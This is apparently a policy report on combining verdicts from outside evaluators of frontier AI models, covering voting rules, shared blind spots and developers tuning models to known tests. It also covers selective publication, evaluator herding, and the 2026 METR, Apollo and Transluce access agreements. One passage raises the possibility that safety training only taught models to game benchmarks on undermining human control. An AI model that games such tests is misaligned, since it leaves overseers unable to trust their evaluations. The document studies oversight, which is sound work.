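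When evaluators have different thresholds, the rule for combining their verdicts also determines whose threshold applies. If five evaluators measure a model perfectly, a single-alarm rule stops it once it crosses the lowest of their five thresholds, while a majority rule stops it once it crosses the middle one. People who disagree about the voting rule may therefore be disagreeing about how much risk is acceptable.

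### The Condorcet jury theorem

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the usual mathematical argument for majority rule in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority does worse than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches zero.

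When the evaluators face a dangerous model, p = 0.8, so one evaluator is right 80% of the time. A majority vote is right 90% of the time with three evaluators, 94% with five and 98% with nine.

For evaluators, p has to be above one half on dangerous models specifically, because overall accuracy can be misleading. If one model in ten is dangerous, an evaluator that always gives an all-clear is right 90% of the time, but a majority of such evaluators will never catch a dangerous model. Token budgets that are too small could easily cause a less extreme version of this problem. Suppose each of five evaluators catches only 40% of dangerous models. A majority of the five catches 32%, and a majority of nine such evaluators catches only 27%. A single-alarm rule with five evaluators would still catch 92%, so that rule is much safer than majority voting when evaluators tend to underrate models.

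The theorem also fails if evaluators share errors. Suppose, as in the earlier blind-spot example, that half of each evaluator's misses come from a cause that affects all evaluators, and that half of the false alarms do too. Each evaluator's miss rate stays at 20% and its false-alarm rate at 10%.

| Alarms needed | Dangers missed, independent | Dangers missed, half shared | Safe models stopped, independent | Safe models stopped, half shared |
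|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 41% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| 3 (a majority) | 5.8% | 11.0% | 0.9% | 5.1% |

When evaluators share errors, the single-alarm rule loses its main advantage, a very low miss rate, though it also produces fewer false stops because false alarms tend to fall on the same models. The majority rule produces more misses and more false stops. However many evaluators vote, the majority will never catch more than 90% of dangerous models, because the blind spot hides the other 10% from all of them.

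When evaluators' errors are shared, requiring a second alarm is worthwhile. It cuts the share of safe models stopped from 28% to 7.4% and raises the share of missed dangers by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the errors were fully shared, all five evaluators would always give the same verdict, and the choice of rule would make no difference.

### Combining estimates before applying the threshold

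Reducing scores to yes-or-no verdicts discards useful information. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50%, and three evaluators report 48%, 49% and 80%. The model would be released under a majority rule because two of the three scores are below the threshold, even though the average is 59%, well above it.

We can compare this method with the voting rules. Suppose each evaluator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and dangerous models truly score 58.4% while safe ones score 37.2%. With a threshold of 50%, each evaluator again misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones. If the official averages the five scores before applying the threshold, the standard deviation of the error falls to 4.5 points.

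| Rule, with five independent evaluators | Dangers missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of verdicts | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Average score above 50% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Two alarms | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Average score above 47% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Averaging at 50% produces fewer errors of both kinds than the majority rule, and averaging at 47% produces fewer of both than the two-alarm rule. Shared errors reduce the benefit here too. If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging at 50% misses 14% of dangers and stops 5% of safe models.

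To average scores, evaluators have to share more than verdicts. They need a common scale, because 60% on one set of tasks may represent more ability than 80% on another. They can link their scales by sharing a few tasks, or estimate each task's difficulty with the method CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. They should also report their uncertainty. If the evaluator that reported 80% had a standard error of 30 points and the other two had standard errors of 10, the 80% should get one ninth as much weight as each of the other scores. The weighted average would then be 50.2%, almost exactly on the line.

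The official also has to know how each evaluator got its score, because a higher score honestly obtained with a larger token budget should replace the lower scores, not be averaged with them.

### Disagreement as a reason to test again

An official could release a model if all five evaluators clear it, stop it if all five raise an alarm, and order a deeper investigation if they disagree. Suppose the investigators wrongly clear 2% of dangerous models and wrongly stop 2% of safe ones, whatever the five evaluators found. If the evaluators' errors are independent, this procedure wrongly clears 1.4% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 0.8% of safe ones. Both rates are lower than under the majority rule.

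This requires a lot of extra testing, because the evaluators would disagree on 41% of safe models and 67% of dangerous ones. A version with less testing starts with two evaluators and calls in a third only if they disagree. It gives the same verdicts as a majority of three, missing 10.4% of dangerous models and stopping 2.8% of safe ones, but averages only about 2.2 evaluations per model.

This approach depends on evaluators disagreeing when something is wrong. If half of their misses are shared, the five-evaluator procedure misses 10.8% of dangers, almost as many as the majority rule does, because a shared blind spot produces five all-clears and nobody investigates. The official could also investigate a random fifth of the models that get five all-clears. That would reduce the misses to 8.8% if the investigators don't have the same blind spot.

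OpenAI has treated its own uncertainty as a reason to investigate further. In August 2026, it announced that, given test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in a new model, Astra. It gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations, and on September 1 it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Disagreement between evaluators could prompt further investigation in the same way.

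Google sets "alert thresholds" low enough to flag a model before it reaches the main threshold. An alert leads to a closer assessment, with outside experts "as needed". If that assessment shows the model is still far from the main threshold, Google may change the alert threshold. That is sensible if the first setting was too cautious, but outsiders can judge the change only if Google publishes its reason.

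Each rule requires evaluators to share different things:

| Rule | What evaluators need to share |
|---|---|
| Any alarm counts | Verdicts, a common threshold, and the evidence behind an alarm |
| Majority | Verdicts, a common threshold, and enough about methods to show whose errors may overlap |
| Average, then threshold | Scores on a common scale, uncertainty, and settings |
| Test again after a split | Verdicts before the decision, then records of the runs, settings, and continued access to the model |

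For closed models, continued access may be the hardest of these to arrange.

### Who decides when verdicts conflict

None of the three companies commits to any of these rules in its framework. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" inside the company. Both companies may take outside evidence into account, but neither gives an outside evaluator's alarm a fixed weight.

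Anthropic's policy is the most explicit about disagreement. When the company publishes an outside review of one of its risk reports, the reviewer must say whether it disagrees with any key claim and why. Anthropic asks for the review within 30 days and doesn't restrict the reviewer's criticisms, except to protect confidential information. But its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The policy requires a review only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much of the report that outsiders can't properly judge it. Anthropic may also divide a report among reviewers by expertise, so each part might get only one outside opinion.

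The main laws on these frameworks leave much of the detail to the companies. According to Stelling and colleagues, the EU's AI Act lets developers show compliance by signing a code that requires a framework, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but what counts as a violation is unclear. It would be hard to penalize a company for ignoring an outside warning if its framework didn't commit it to act on one.

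One official decides the verdict in the classified US test of hacking ability, so if that official wrongly clears a model, there can be no conflicting verdict to prompt a second look.

A company could promise to delay release if an outside evaluator with an adequate test raises an alarm, and to proceed only after investigating and publishing an explanation. The company would still make the final decision, and evaluators wouldn't have to use the same tasks. The more often evaluators raised false alarms, the more safe models would be delayed. With the five evaluators above, 41% of safe models would be delayed, and a company that chose its own evaluators could reduce that figure by picking lenient ones.

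## How incentives act on shared and separate methods

A company that chooses its own evaluators may prefer lenient ones, and an evaluator that needs the company's permission to test the next model may not want a reputation for strictness. The calculations so far were based on the assumption that developers don't react to the tests and that evaluators report whatever they find. In practice, a developer can tune its models to a single known test, or pick the most convenient result from several different tests.

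### Tuning to a known test

A test covers only a sample of what a model can do, and evaluators assume that the sample is representative. A developer that knows the test can make it unrepresentative. Suppose that hacking consists of 100 skills, that a model has 60 of them, and that the standard test checks 20. The model should show about 12 of those 20. If the developer trains away exactly those 12, the model still has 48 skills, but every evaluator that uses the standard test would report zero. An evaluator that checked 20 of the other skills would still find about 12.

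This can happen without dishonesty. A team that has to get a model below a threshold will work on whatever improves its score, because it can measure the score but not the danger directly.

On ordinary benchmarks, developers want high scores, so tuning pushes scores up. This is probably one reason open-weight models look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones. Tuning may also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. Two possible explanations were that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do and that its earlier scores had been too low.

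Tests of whether models would undermine human control have the same weakness. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training made models safer or only taught them to game the benchmarks.

Volkswagen, for example, deliberately tuned its diesel cars to the official laboratory emissions test. Their software recognized the test and fully controlled pollution only while it was running. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found far more pollution than the laboratory test had shown. Repeating the official test, however carefully, would not have exposed the software.

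Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, and the obvious way is to keep the tasks secret. But an evaluator that tests a closed model through the developer's servers has to send the tasks there, so the tasks may stay secret for only one round unless the developer agrees not to store them. Secrecy also doesn't help if developers know which subjects the shared test leaves out, because they would have little reason to build safeguards for those subjects.

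### Picking the convenient result

When evaluators use separate methods, a developer will find it harder to tune a model to all of them but will have more varied results to choose from. Suppose again that five evaluators each miss 20% of dangerous models. The table compares two arrangements. In one, every result is public and a single alarm blocks the model's release. In the other, the developer can release the model if it gets one all-clear, and nobody sees the other results.

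| Evaluators' misses | Dangers missed if every result is public | Dangers missed if one all-clear is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | 67% |
| Half shared | 10% | 50% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% |

Independent errors give the best protection when all the results come out and the worst when the developer controls which ones do. The case for separate methods therefore depends heavily on who controls publication. (The single-alarm rule also stops many safe models, as before.)

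An all-clear should also reassure an official less when the developer can hide other results. In the earlier example, an all-clear from the only evaluator lowered the chance of danger from 10% to 2.4%. If the developer tried five independent evaluators and showed the official one all-clear, the chance would fall only to 6.9%, because two thirds of dangerous models would get an all-clear from at least one of the five.

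A developer can also get lenient results without hiding unfavorable ones. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict and raise an alarm on 30% of the models they test, the other half are lenient and raise one on 10%, and developers stop working with any evaluator that raises an alarm. After five models each, 17% of the strict evaluators and 59% of the lenient ones still have access. More than three quarters of the remaining evaluators are then lenient, although none has changed its methods or lied.

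Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own reviewers, which experts have called a concern. OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, and that the public rarely learns whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

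### Company ratings, credit ratings and pollution audits

Several agencies rate companies on their environmental and social conduct, each with its own method. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six of these raters. The correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, meaning how raters judged a company on the same topic. They attributed 38% to scope, meaning which topics a rater included, and 6% to the weights given to each topic. Scope is roughly like an AI evaluator's threat model, and measurement is roughly like its tasks, elicitation and scoring. If AI evaluators disagree for similar reasons, agreeing on threat models and on how to weigh the results could still leave more than half of their disagreement.

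A rater's general opinion of a company also seemed to influence the scores it gave that company on particular topics. An evaluator that thinks well of an AI developer could make the same mistake. But nobody knows a company's true score for good conduct, so the study can't show which raters were wrong or whether closer agreement would have made the scores more accurate.

Credit-rating agencies have much more in common, since they all judge whether a borrower will repay. The borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from the two older agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, rose. Those ratings also became worse at predicting defaults and less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. One explanation is that a reputation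 for accuracy is worth less to an agency when its customers can easily go elsewhere.

The finding is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for differences between industries. But if Becker and Milbourn are right, adding an evaluator could make the existing ones less accurate, an effect the earlier calculations left out.

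The evidence on pollution audits is stronger because it comes from an experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator and randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other teams to remeasure pollution at some of the plants. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

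Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% did. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

Both groups of auditors measured the same pollutants against the same limits, so shared limits had not been enough to make reports honest. Auditors reported more truthfully when the plants no longer chose or paid them and someone checked their work. These reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Plants also had reason to fear a regulator if a report showed too much pollution, while an AI developer may have no such regulator. Rechecking is also less conclusive for AI, because a second team can show that the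 first ran its test honestly, but not that the test covered the right dangers.

### Herding

An evaluator herds when it softens or hides an unusual result to stay close to other evaluators' results. Unlike the students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, it may have reasons to report an answer it doesn't believe. Its mistakes look more like bad luck than incompetence if every other evaluator made them too. It may also fear that a developer will not invite it back.

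Suppose three evaluators test a model whose true score is 60%, and they get 45%, 60% and 75%. If they report these results honestly, the average is exactly right. Now suppose they publish in that order, and each later evaluator reports a figure halfway between its own result and the average of those already published. The second reports 52.5% and the third about 62%. The average falls to 53%, and the first evaluator's result has 62.5% of the weight only because it came first. The gap between the highest and lowest reports also shrinks from 30 points to 17, so an official would see closer agreement even though the average is less accurate.

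Herding is especially harmful when an evaluator withholds an outlying result that came from better elicitation, because that result is the most useful one. Sharing a few tasks could make evaluators more willing to publish outliers, since matching scores on those tasks would show that they had run the test properly. But if they shared the whole method, they would have fewer ways to find anything unusual.

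Outsiders can look for herding by checking whether evaluators' results are suspiciously close. If three evaluators each have an independent chance error of 5 points, their highest and lowest scores will differ by about 8 points on average. If the gap is less than 2 points on model after model, someone is probably adjusting the results. Outsiders would need results for many models to be confident, and evaluators who ran the same tasks might agree this closely without herding.

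Developers haven't always withdrawn access from evaluators that criticized them publicly. In May 2026, METR published its view that Anthropic's argument about automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR also wrote an updated review, but it published both versions and told readers to refer to the original. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. In November, METR publicly disagreed again, about the early warning threshold. In both cases, however, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so these reviews don't show how a developer would treat an evaluator that called a model too dangerous to release.

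### Who chose the methods and who could publish in 2026

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But because OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI may have been able to block METR's verdict too, since it rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided.

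The October and November agreements gave evaluators firmer rights. Anthropic's chief executive had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies then sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The table shows some of the terms that evaluators and companies have disclosed.

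| Evaluator and developer | Choice of methods | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol) | METR used its own tasks and harness | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR at Anthropic (October) | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| METR at OpenAI (November) | METR sets its own priorities and experiments within one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
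| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff test four agreed claims over four months, with limited access | Two public reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Reviews OpenAI's tests and can use some of its own | Editorial control, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Uses its own platform to study models' inner workings | Will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

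The developer often decides what an evaluator may study, even when the evaluator chooses how to study it. METR can design its own experiments on OpenAI's training run, but those experiments can't detect a danger that arose in a different run. Transluce can ask for more access during its project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know about the gaps.

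OpenAI's arrangements also provide less than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't let OpenAI redact a finding just for being unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so Apollo might not be able to report a problem that an employee points out. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

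Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, privileged legal communications and details of model architecture. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms protect METR's conclusions better than its evidence. After Anthropic heavily redacted the October assessment, METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

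A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about these redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. If a second evaluator reached a different estimate, outsiders without the full report also couldn't tell whether it had used a different method or seen different evidence.

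Redactions don't always remove so much. METR had earlier assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Exercises like that one could become harder to organize. Reuters reported that the companies were discussing a ban on evaluators working inside two of them at once. The ban would protect trade secrets but also stop one team from applying the same method at two companies simultaneously. The companies also discussed having employees watch the embedded teams, which could make it harder for evaluators to keep their tests secret.

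Money seems to influence evaluators less than access does in these agreements. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment, though it received free tokens, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. Both still need the developer's permission to do another assessment.

### Remedies that keep methods separate

Most of the proposed remedies change who pays, chooses or checks an evaluator and don't require evaluators to use the same test.

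| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Does it need a shared method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | An evaluator losing income because of an alarm | Losing access because of an alarm | No, unless the fund prescribes one |
| Assignment by a third party | A developer picking a lenient evaluator | An assigned evaluator missing a danger | No |
| Registering methods in advance | Changing the method to get a preferred result | Committing to a bad method | No |
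| Publishing every result | A developer hiding alarms | An evaluator softening its own result | No, only a clear account of each method |
| Rechecking some evaluations | Careless or false reports | A flaw in the method itself | Only between the evaluator and whoever checks it |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, an estimated $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. The plan therefore combines pooled funding with assigned evaluators. Pooled funding alone would do little for evaluators that already refuse payment, and if evaluators were only rotated, a company could replace one lenient evaluator with another.

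The fund would also keep a list of approved evaluation methods. Koivula and Tlaie want the list to change with the technology, but a narrow list could still push every evaluator toward the same test. The fund could instead approve evaluators who correctly measure known samples, such as a computer program with a fixed success rate, and let them choose their own methods for real models.

Assigning evaluators to AI developers is harder than assigning pollution auditors because few evaluators are qualified in any one subject. Developers also have good reasons to screen people who will see their secrets, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff. A third party could keep a list of evaluators who have passed such screening and choose among them at random for each model. A developer that refused the choice would have to explain why in public. Even with only two qualified teams, the developer couldn't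 count on getting the more lenient one.

If evaluators register a method in advance, a developer that reads the plan can tune its model to the test. Evaluators can avoid this by leaving the plan with a third party until the results come out, or by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the document that doesn't reveal its contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. A strict ban on changes would force evaluators to keep using a weaker method, so they should still be free to depart from the plan if they find a better way to elicit an ability, as long as they report the results from both methods.

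To make sure evaluators publish every result, someone has to record each evaluation when it begins. If a public register lists five evaluations and only three reports appear, readers know that two are missing. Evaluators could withhold dangerous details and still publish the verdict, score and main settings. OpenAI's ban on publishing results for internal-only models would leave a large gap in the register, because a model can do harm inside a company before release.

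Rechecks are the best answer to heavy redaction. A second team with the same access could examine the hidden evidence and state publicly whether it supports the first team's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation, like the board that inspects American financial auditors. Transluce's agreement includes a more modest safeguard, which is that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report. That committee is supposed to be independent of the company's management, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

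Evaluators also need enough time to use whatever freedom they have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and UK AISI got less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They consider periods of more than 20 working days, which would let evaluators design tests for a particular model, fix faults and rerun them. Longer periods also take up developers' staff time and can delay releases. A team with only a few days will mostly run existing tests, often the same ones other evaluators use.
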